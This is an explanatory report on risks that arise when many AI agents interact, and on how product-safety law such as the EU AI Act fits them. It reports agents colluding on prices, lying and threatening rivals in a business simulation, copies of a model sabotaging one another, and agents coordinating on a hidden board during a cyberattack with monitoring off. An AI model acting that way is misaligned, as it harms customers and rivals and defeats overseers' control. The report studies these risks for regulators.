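# Regulating emergent population-level risks from interacting AI agents

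## AI agents and how law regulates a single AI system

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, planning a step, acting, observing the result and repeating. Companies use agents to write software, process insurance claims and answer customers, and individuals use them to check in to flights or manage their accounts. Agents that work on the same files, markets and websites affect one another, and their interaction can cause harm even when each one does its own job properly. AI law, however, mostly deals with a single system that one company puts on the market for a stated use. The most influential AI law, the European Union's AI Act, predates the wide use of agents.

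### What an agent is and what links agents

An agent booking a trip can search for flights, find that the cheap fare has gone, try another airport and then pay. A language model that answers a single prompt cannot do this, because nothing feeds the result of one step into the next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts software as an agent only if it has this feedback loop, however capable its model. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the report for the Australian government.

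A program called the harness surrounds the model and runs the loop. It turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text, and it can pause at set points for a person's approval. Further software, the scaffold, gives the model its tools, memory and access to outside services. The same model can therefore drive one agent that drafts emails and another that sends payments, with very different risks. When Reid and colleagues say that an agent "plans", they mean only that it produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person. They make no claim about understanding or intent, and the same caution applies to agents that "negotiate" or "collude".

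A link is any channel through which one agent affects another, whether or not they exchange messages. Two coding agents that edit the same files are linked because each works on files the other has changed. Two pricing agents on one marketplace are linked if each sets its price based on the other's. Public websites and directories can link agents whose owners have never heard of each other. Many agents pick up new tools from public directories, and Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship in 6% of those tools in early 2025 and 62% a year later. An agent that fetches a tool today will therefore often run something that another agent wrote.

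A population is a set of agents that can affect one another, whoever owns them. Two running copies of one model count as two members because each has its own context, meaning the instructions, messages and tool results it has received so far, which shapes what it does next. If one copy reads a false statement in a shared document, the other is unaffected until the statement reaches it. A company that sells one agent product to a thousand customers therefore puts at least a thousand agents into use, and possibly many more, since some agents can start further copies to share their work.

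### Three tiers of governance

Who can intervene in a population of agents depends on who governs those agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents are certain to share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, an insurer that runs its own claims pipeline can inspect, change or stop any agent in it, and it trusts the agents because it knows where they came from.

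Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they either negotiate among themselves or take from a platform. Contracts cover matters such as liability and disputes, while shared infrastructure supplies message formats and identity checks. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both work within the framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization. A closer example is Amazon's marketplace, where retailers' pricing systems change prices many times a day in response to competitors. Amazon sets the rules, but each retailer governs only its own system.

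In an open environment, agents with unknown owners interact and no single authority governs them all. An agent cannot assume that its counterparty is honest, or even that it is an AI. Participants can adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation, but the infrastructure for this is largely immature. The payments industry was the first to develop it. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. Some agents have also begun to build the infrastructure themselves. In the AI Village, a public experiment that the non-profit Sage has run for over a year, agents from several companies share a digital environment and have set up a public code repository through which outside agents can find and contact them.

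Reid and colleagues present the tier as the result of a choice, which an organisation makes by deciding to operate in an open environment. This conflicts with one of their own warnings. A company may build a service agent for human customers and regard the whole system as its own, until a customer sends a personal agent instead. The system then contains an agent that the company does not control, though the company never chose to let one in. The framework also assumes that an organisation governs at least one agent in any encounter. It leaves out encounters between two private individuals' agents, even though these agents also belong to the wider population.

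Four practices that organisations use to control agents become harder at higher tiers. The first is attribution, which means tracing an outcome to the agents that produced it and to the people or organisations behind them. For a single agent, this requires keeping records. With several agents, the records are in different places, perhaps at different companies, and there may be no faulty step to find. The second is authorisation, which means ensuring that each agent acts on someone's authority. This becomes harder when agents can start other agents, because someone must check that each new agent has no more authority than the agent that started it and stops running when its task is done.

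Oversight requires that people can follow what agents do and intervene. Each added agent produces more actions and messages to review, and agents produce them faster than people can review them. Evaluation establishes, before release and during use, whether a system is fit for its purpose. An organisation can test its own agents together, but it cannot test them with a competitor's agents in its laboratory, and in an open environment it does not know which agents they will meet.

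The problem is partly familiar, because firms have always had to coordinate fallible people. Reid and colleagues accept that narrow permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers all carry over from human organisations. Other practices do not carry over. A manager can interrupt a mistake that spreads at the speed of office correspondence, but can hardly stop one that passes through a dozen agents in seconds. Dismissal and liability deter employees but not agents. Agents can also be identical copies that all have the same flaw, unlike the members of any human workforce.

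### How far deployment has gone

Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups about how industry was using agents in mid-2026. They name ten of these people, so the findings are informed testimony, not survey results. They found two common patterns. Inside organisations, agents help staff with code, research and scheduling, where a person or a program can check the output. In outward-facing work, companies allow agents only narrow jobs, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. When several agents handle one query, they mostly work one at a time, each passing it to the next.

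Deliberate coordination among agents was rare. The main exception was commercial coding tools, which start several worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions, but they noted that different employees' assistants may interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Nobody designs such populations, so a company that counts only its planned multi-agent systems will miss them.

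Surveys show that the use of AI agents is growing, mainly in large firms. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), deployment in 2025 was still below 10% in nearly all business functions. In a global survey that the consultancy McKinsey published in August, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share in smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The Stanford and McKinsey figures are closer than they look, because a firm that uses agents only in its software department counts towards McKinsey's 40% but not towards Stanford's figures for other functions.

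It is less clear how much freedom companies give these agents. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. That figure is old for this field, but more recent data also suggest caution. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% said that they let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks, or were preparing to do so within a year. In August, 56% said so. Company practice seldom changes that much in a month, so part of the drop may reflect who answered. The question also combines what firms already do with what they plan to do.

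Agents face weaker checks outside companies, since a person who installs one at home needs no approval from a risk or compliance department. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, soon became the fastest-growing project on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a similar agent called Hermes followed in March. Both pursue open-ended requests with considerable autonomy. Reid and colleagues observe that such agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

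Something similar may be happening at work. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, found in mid-2026 that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, while only 35% of businesses with ten or more staff reported using it. Employees who adopt tools on their own may explain part of the gap. The figures suggest that an employer's inventory is a poor guide to the AI its staff use, but they are only weak evidence about agents because they cover AI of every kind and include use for education.

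### The product-safety pattern

The AI Act takes its basic method from product safety law. A lift's manufacturer can judge whether the cable will hold, but the buyer cannot, so the law makes the manufacturer prove that it will hold before the sale. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the Act applies this method to software.

The EU AI Act starts from a definition of the system and its purpose. The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use, such as deciding who gets access to education. A high-risk system has to pass an assessment before release, against requirements such as accuracy and robustness. The Act divides the duties between named roles, including the provider, which develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses an AI system in its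 work. After release, the provider monitors how the system performs and reports serious incidents to the authorities, who can have it withdrawn. Most of these duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems, because lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 for some types of system and August 2028 for others.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider this method arguably appropriate for conventional AI, and even for systems that generate text or images. A developer can test a credit-scoring model for accuracy under fixed conditions and give a bank a useful result. The method works when the system has a clear boundary at release, its risks stay fairly stable, and it is obvious who holds each duty. Even a single agent fits these conditions poorly, because its risks change with the tools and permissions it receives after the sale. Recent laws in California and New York avoid part of this difficulty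 by placing duties on large developers instead of on classes of system, but they still regulate each company separately. The Cooperative AI Foundation pointed out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that developers also build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact.

A hypothetical case shows where interaction falls outside the pattern. Suppose that twenty universities each have 200 places and use admissions agents from several vendors. Each successful applicant holds two offers on average and accepts one, so half of all offers are accepted and every admissions agent sends 400. The applicants have personal agents, which file more applications when places look scarce. One year the personal agents double the number of applications. The universities now compete for the same strong candidates, who each hold four offers, so 400 offers fill only 100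 places. The following year every admissions agent allows for the lower acceptance rate and sends 800 offers. Because offers are now plentiful, the personal agents file fewer applications, half of all offers are accepted again, and 400 students arrive at each university for 200 places.

Each vendor had defined its system as one admissions agent with one purpose, which left out the applicants' agents. Before release, each vendor assessed its agent on past applications with a steady acceptance rate, and the agent rightly passed. To find the problem, the vendor would also have had to simulate nineteen other universities and all the applicants' agents. Every vendor is a provider and every university is a deployer, but an applicant who uses an agent privately is neither, and nobody holds either role for the whole population of agents. When the vendors monitor their products, they see in the logs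 that the agents applied the right formula correctly. A university that wants to report an incident has to name the system that malfunctioned, but no system did.

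## What makes a risk emergent at the level of a population

The admissions agents did their jobs correctly, and the universities still ended up with twice as many students as places. This is an emergent population-level risk, meaning a risk of harm that comes from interaction among agents and that nobody could find by testing each agent alone. A risk that such testing could find is not emergent. It may still be serious, but the usual methods for checking single systems can deal with it.

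*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) recounts a case that involved no AI. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen watched two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs push an out-of-print biology book to $23,698,655.93. Suppose one program always charges 99% of its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper, and the other always charges 125%, because its owner has better reviews. Each rule makes business sense, and an inspector who saw only one of the programs would find nothing wrong with it. But together they raise the price by about 24% every round, so a $50 book passes $1 million after 47 rounds.

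Examining an agent alone means that the inspector may read its instructions, run it on its own tasks as often as they like, and compare the results with what its owner wants. They do not connect it to other agents or simulate how others would react, because that would be testing a small population.

Some researchers define emergence more strictly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, calls a group's behaviour emergent only if nobody can deduce or explain it from the behaviour of the individual components. Regulators can use the weaker condition, because they need to know whether checking agents one at a time would have revealed the danger, even if the explanation is simple once found.

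### Large harms that are not emergent

Many small harms can add up to a large one without any interaction between agents. If 1,000 customer-service agents each handle 200 refund requests a day and wrongly refuse 1% of them, they turn down 2,000 valid requests every day. An inspector could find this total by measuring one agent's error rate and multiplying.

Correlated failure means that many agents fail at once because they share a model, data or instructions. Suppose that 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail on a typical day, and more than 20 fail on fewer than one day in 500. If a shared trigger causes every failure, such as a data feed that is corrupted on 1% of days, all 1,000 agents fail on those days and none fail on the others.

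Over those hundred days, both populations have about 1,000 failures in 100,000 agent-days, where an agent-day is one agent running for one day. The rate per agent is 1% a day in both cases, so a regulator who limits only that rate cannot tell them apart. The firm that runs the agents can, because a few spare staff could cover for 20 agents failing at once, but not for 1,000.

Neither case is emergent, because each agent would fail in the same way if the others did not exist. An inspector could test each agent separately on the corrupted feed, compare the results, and predict that all of them would fail when it arrived. The inspector would not need to know how the agents affect one another.

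Buying agents from different vendors may not make their failures independent. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and rated how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o even used some of the same phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

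These scores probably exaggerate the likeness. Jiang and colleagues judged them against scores for answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river.

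Neither study measured how much people's answers would resemble each other. Similar metaphors are only indirect evidence that two models would mishandle the same insurance claim. A buyer who mixes vendors should not assume that their models will fail independently, but nobody can yet say how often they would fail together.

A cascade, in which one agent's failure spreads to others through the links between them, is closer to an emergent risk. Suppose an agent that receives a false document has a 30% chance of passing it on through each of its links. If every agent has three onward links, each failure causes 0.9 further failures on average, and one initial fault leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 failures. With four links the average is 1.2, and the fault can spread through the whole population. Testing single agents could reveal the initial fault and the 30% chance, but not whether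 ten agents would fail or thousands, because that depends on the links. The reach of a cascade can therefore be emergent even though it starts with an ordinary defect.

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale risks tied to the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models. A model that could help one person make a biological weapon may pose such a risk without any interaction among agents. The harm to the overcrowded universities is emergent but far too small to be systemic in this sense, and the agents involved could run on less powerful models. Darius and colleagues use the term more broadly, for events that seriously impair a system of people and technology or damage social values, whatever model is involved.

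### Groups with preferences that their members lack

In the naming game, two randomly paired agents each pick a name from the same list and score points if they match. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024, later published in *Science Advances*) studies this game, mostly in populations of 24 copies of one language model. Both agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent received a record of its last five interactions, but its instructions did not mention a wider group. With ten letters to choose from, populations of each of the four models tested settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the models.

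Some letters won far more often than others, even though no letter was better than another, and the favourites differed between models. To find the cause, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M. None of the four models had a detectable preference before play began. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first picks, yet its populations favoured M.

The bias first appeared in an agent's third interaction. After a match, Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated the successful letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched to their partner's. These habits were the same for both letters, so second picks were still evenly split. But after two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. Across the most likely histories, 56% of third picks were M. Agents then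 met M more often, matched on it more often and repeated it, until the whole population used it.

Baronchelli concludes that someone could inspect every agent and still miss the group's preference. This is true if the inspector checks only each agent's first choice. An inspector who gave a single agent invented histories would notice the skew, which is how Flint Ashery and colleagues traced it, but would learn only that certain histories tilt the agent's next choice. Predicting that the whole population would adopt M also requires working out how often those histories occur and how the agents' choices affect later rounds.

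Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents organised themselves. They point out that the simulation's code makes an agent keep the last word it matched on, which favours agreement in later rounds. They also described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the same word. The models may therefore have been reproducing research from their training data.

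*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) responds that the models believed they had a single opponent. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the population would never have agreed. An agent also cannot work out which letter should win just from knowing that such games converge. The data-leakage criticism is stronger against the claim of spontaneous agreement than against the finding of bias. The source of the behaviour also matters less to a regulator than to a social scientist, because a bias from training data is no easier to find by testing agents one at a time.

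A shared preference for the letter M is harmless, so *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. Interaction strengthened some individual preferences, reversed others, and created new ones. Single agents of all four models showed almost no preference between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

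Group size also mattered. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A test with five agents would have missed the reversal. The agents were only choosing words in a game, though, and nobody has shown that the same groups would treat people differently in tasks such as handling job applications.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied a simpler kind of influence. They gave each of 50 copies of a model one of two opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it what all the others thought and asked which opinion it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted almost all the results:

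P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

P is the probability that the agent chooses the first opinion, and m is the group's current balance of opinion, from −1 (everyone holds the second) to +1 (everyone holds the first). β is the strength of conformity, and h is the agent's own bias towards the first opinion.

When β = 2 and h = 0.25, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 73% of the time, and a large population that starts evenly divided ends with about 99% in favour of it. If 90% of the group starts with the second opinion instead (m = −0.8), the same agent chooses the first opinion only 10% of the time. Since 10% of the group already holds the first opinion, the split stays the same, even though every member leans towards the first opinion.

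In the experiments, Google's Gemma 3 could get stuck like this on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. On a question about gender, adding 35 agents with a fixed opinion changed the opinion of a population of 50, and the change lasted after the 35 were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups "misaligned" because they hold the opposite of the opinion they would reach from an even start, regardless of which opinion is right. The agents had no memory and no arguments to consider, and conformity may be weaker when agents have evidence about the question.

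### Pricing agents that avoid competition

The evidence of harm is clearer for prices, because customers pay them. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) describes autonomous algorithmic collusion as pricing algorithms learning to avoid competition without explicit instructions. Calvano and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In a simulated market, their programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They kept prices high by responding to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually raising prices again over several periods. But it was doubtful that firms would use such programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them.

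In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models, which are trained before they enter the market, in a similar setting where two firms sell competing products over 300 periods. Each firm's agent, running on GPT-4, saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and then set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not suggest cooperation or reveal that the rival was a program. The agents could affect each other only through prices.

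Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and both produced prices above the competitive level. One prompt stressed that the agent should not undermine profitability, and with it the two firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would. The other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, but the average price was still 1.69 times unit cost. The demand formula gives a competitive price of 1.47 times unit cost and a monopoly price of 1.92 times, so this average was about halfway between the two.

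An inspector who tested one of these pricing agents alone would probably have approved it. Fish and colleagues tested several models as the only seller in a market, where good performance means finding the monopoly price, and chose GPT-4 because it performed best. Asking the model would not have helped either, since ChatGPT responded that it would not help a user collude.

Agents might charge high prices simply because each is a poor competitor, so high prices alone do not prove that interaction is the cause. Some agents even charged more than the monopoly price, which is the price that would maximize the two firms' combined profit. But when Fish and colleagues paired agents with different prompts, the agent with the profit-focused prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself, so its price depended on its rival. Agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, up and down.

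Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents' notes influenced their prices. They reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up on average. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the prospect of retaliation helps keep prices up.

The main runs are from the winter of 2023–24, but Fish and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. It also held when demand fluctuated and when one firm had the better product. The market is still much simpler than a real one, with a fixed number of sellers and constant costs. These experiments are the closest to ordinary business use of any on emergent risk, and neither firm has to ask its agent for anything improper.

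### Two taxonomies and their evidence

Researchers have proposed other risks besides pricing and group bias. The Cooperative AI Foundation sorts failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite shared goals, conflict is failure to cooperate because goals differ, and collusion is cooperation that harms others, as in the pricing experiments. The naming game fits none of these categories, because its agents cooperate successfully and the problem is what they agree on.

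The Foundation also lists seven factors that make failures more likely:

- private information
- the structure of the network that links the agents
- competition that rewards bad behaviour
- feedback loops between agents that adapt to one another
- difficulty in making trustworthy commitments
- new goals or abilities that arise in a group
- security weaknesses specific to multi-agent systems

Darius and colleagues begin with feedback between a group and its members. The group tends to settle down if some feedback encourages a behaviour and some restrains it, but if all the feedback encourages it, the behaviour runs out of control, as the booksellers' prices did. They identify nine risks from examples and earlier research, and look for more in two scenarios.

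The first scenario is a smart electricity grid, with agents at every level from household appliances to trade between countries. Trading agents may all buy or sell at once, keep prices high without an agreement, or cause chaotic price swings because their strategies differ. They may also develop their own signals. Such failures could cause blackouts as well as financial losses. In the second, agents act for both welfare authorities and citizens. One agent misjudges a person early on and others adopt the judgement, which creates a social ranking that nobody designed and that is hard to contest.

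The table shows what the main categories rest on.

| Category | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Both | Simulated markets, with Q-learning programs and with language models |
| A few agents controlling many | Darius and colleagues | Naming game: between 2% and 67% of the population, depending mainly on the model, could overturn a convention |
| Mismanaged shared resources | Darius and colleagues | A simulation with 15 language models, in which the best had a survival rate below 54% |
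| Echo chambers | Darius and colleagues | A simulated social network with only AI users |
| Poor communication; oversensitivity to other agents' changes | Darius and colleagues | Mainly experiments with simpler learning programs, some in small artificial worlds |
| Declining quality as agents train on one another's output; unpredictable evolution | Darius and colleagues | Argument and expert expectation |
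| Herding, chaotic prices and private signals in a smart grid | Darius and colleagues | Scenario, though herding is well known in finance |
| Implicit social scoring | Darius and colleagues | Scenario |
| Most of the seven risk factors | Cooperative AI Foundation | Expectation: in February 2025 the Foundation wrote that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged |

Even the categories with the best support rest mostly on simulations. The clearest cases outside the laboratory, such as the booksellers' prices and the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, involved conventional trading or pricing programs. The scenarios describe how harm could arise and so suggest what to monitor, but they cannot show how likely that harm is. The smart-grid scenario, for instance, assumes that capable agents already run each level of the grid.

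### Whether "emergent" only means "not yet analysed"

A sceptic might say that "emergent" is merely a name for whatever nobody has analysed yet. Anyone who knows both booksellers' formulas can predict the price with simple arithmetic. Research on language models partly supports this view. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to calculate what whole populations would do. With two words and a memory of five interactions, there are only 1,365 possible histories. The calculations closely matched experiments with the models. De Marzo and colleagues likewise used single agents' responses to predict how many stubborn agents it would take to tip a group.

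In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues instead that experts can predict a merely complicated system by taking it apart, but nobody can infer the behaviour of a complex system from its parts in isolation. He therefore calls the failure of risk-based AI regulation "ontological", meaning that it comes from the nature of the system and better risk assessment cannot fix it. The successful predictions count against such a strong claim, because they show that researchers can calculate a group's behaviour from measurements of its members, at least in simple populations.

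But the calculations also depend on facts that can't be learned from any single agent. Flint and colleagues had to know how many agents there were and how they met, and De Marzo and colleagues had to know how opinion was divided at the start. Adding a sixth Llama agent to a group of five can reverse the group's preference even though no agent has changed. A risk can therefore remain emergent after someone has explained it, because applying the explanation requires knowledge of the population. Someone who inspects agents one at a time would still miss the problem.

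Outside simple experiments, the calculation soon becomes impractical. Each additional interaction that an agent can remember roughly quadruples the number of possible histories, so an agent that can remember ten interactions has about 1.4 million possible histories. A working agent's context may contain many thousands of words. In an open environment, nobody knows which agents will interact.

The sceptic's case is stronger when one organisation controls all the agents and can test them together. Testing two of an insurer's claims agents separately may not reveal that they keep raising each other's repair estimates, but the insurer could find this fault by running them together before release.

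## Whether a safety test of one agent holds for a population

Most approvals of AI agents rest on tests of one agent or one model. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, argue that such tests are not enough to license agents for use among other companies' agents. The argument against certifying agents one at a time has four steps:

1. Approval rests on tests of agents in isolation.
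2. An agent's behaviour depends on the agents around it.
3. Some of that dependence appears only over days or weeks.
4. Approval in isolation therefore does not show that a population is safe.

Developers mostly test agents in isolation. In August 2026, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found only two kinds of multi-agent test in system cards, the reports developers publish on the capabilities and safety of new models. One was a set of basic capability tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The other was Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Claude agents lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals there, and Anthropic traced this to training in business and in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, so a test with several agents can reveal faults that a developer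 can fix.

An agent's behaviour can depend on other agents in trivial ways, since any pricing agent that reads its rival's prices will respond to them. A safety certificate comes into doubt if an agent breaks a rule around other agents that it keeps when alone. But a population can also cause harm when no agent's conduct gets worse. One agent that checks a queue too often is a nuisance at worst, while many agents doing so can cause more harm. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents sharing a system with limited bandwidth set up programs that contacted it 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

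If agents behave differently around other agents, a test of one agent misses the difference, even if it appears within an hour. How long the difference takes to appear determines how long a test of a population would have to run.

### Teams compared with single agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, agents wrote a consultancy proposal. These tasks drew on cases that US agencies had brought against companies, such as one over discriminatory lending. In the other two, agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In each task, profit or popularity conflicted with people's welfare.

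The teams did better on the business goals and worse on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. On an ethics scale from 1 to 7, the teams' proposals scored an average of 2.92 points lower than those of single agents. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received the top score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Because an AI model had done the grading, Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals, without telling them which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents 0.72 and the teams 0.38.

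Transcripts suggest why. Manager agents split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but other agents ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible, and the reviewing agent approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself. A tester could discover the narrow focus by giving one agent only the financial projections, but would have to run several agents together to see them shut out those that object.

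The gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the teams' disadvantage on a 0-to-1 scale shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task because single agents and teams improved equally. OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. Testing one Opus 4.5 agent would have predicted the team's ethics score well in two of the three settings, but a tester would have had to run the teams to know which two.

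Agents that nobody has organised into a team can also come into conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. This happened within four hours with every model tested. A test of one copy alone would not have revealed this conflict, because there would have been no other agent to fight.

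Newer models did better here too. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 ended 98% of their 120 runs with a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Even in some of the Mythos 5 runs that ended with a truce, one copy first locked the others out and later restored their access.

More capable agents can still do worse as a group than a single agent does. In another test, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, so that the facts all four held pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, while groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%. Part of the difference comes from the task, because the group has to exchange facts that the single agent already has. But agents in real organisations also hold different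 facts, so the single agent's score would poorly predict the group's.

Some evidence comes from outside planned experiments on groups. According to Anderson, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a hidden message board during a 2026 cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and one of them reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. It is unclear how much being in a group changed the agents' behavior, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests. An agent was also unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so its peers' example may have helped to justify misconduct that had already begun.

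Other agents can restrain misconduct as well as spread it. In issue 472 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which cheating spread among agents working on mathematics problems and other agents then challenged it. Anderson also cites a finding by Papadopoulos and colleagues that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to mitigate. Anderson suspects this may be partly because the ideas that would spread among real agents are hard to simulate.

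### Five towns of ten agents

Emergence AI, a company that builds agents, ran its experiment for much longer in Emergence World, a simulated town with more than 40 locations, live news and weather, and over 120 tools. Agents can talk, publish, trade and vote, and can also punch each other, steal and set buildings on fire. Their energy falls constantly, and they die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by persuading others to vote for their work. They can also propose new rules or the removal of an agent, and a proposal passes with 70% support.

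Akkil and colleagues set up five such towns, each with ten agents in the same ten roles, and planned to run them for 15 days. Four towns used one model each. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. All five towns had the same rules, starting resources and tools.

The table shows one run per town and counts each successful punch, theft or act of arson as a crime. The crime totals for Gemini and GPT-5-mini come from Fortune (2026). The total for Grok and the number of proposals in the Gemini and GPT-5-mini towns come from Gizmodo. The mixed town has two conflicting totals. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* gives 352, while the breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues adds up to 237.

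| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 26 proposals, with 55–85% of votes in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, after about four days | 183 | A few proposals, with high approval |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, after seven days | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes |
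| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 or 352 | The most votes of any town, with approval near 55% |

Low crime did not always mean that a town was doing well. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules but failed to do what they needed to stay alive. All the Gemini agents survived, though they committed more crimes than any other group.

The most relevant result for certification is that each model's agents broke rules at a different rate when they shared a town with other models' agents. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, while GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.4% to 0.5% and Claude's from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the population around it.

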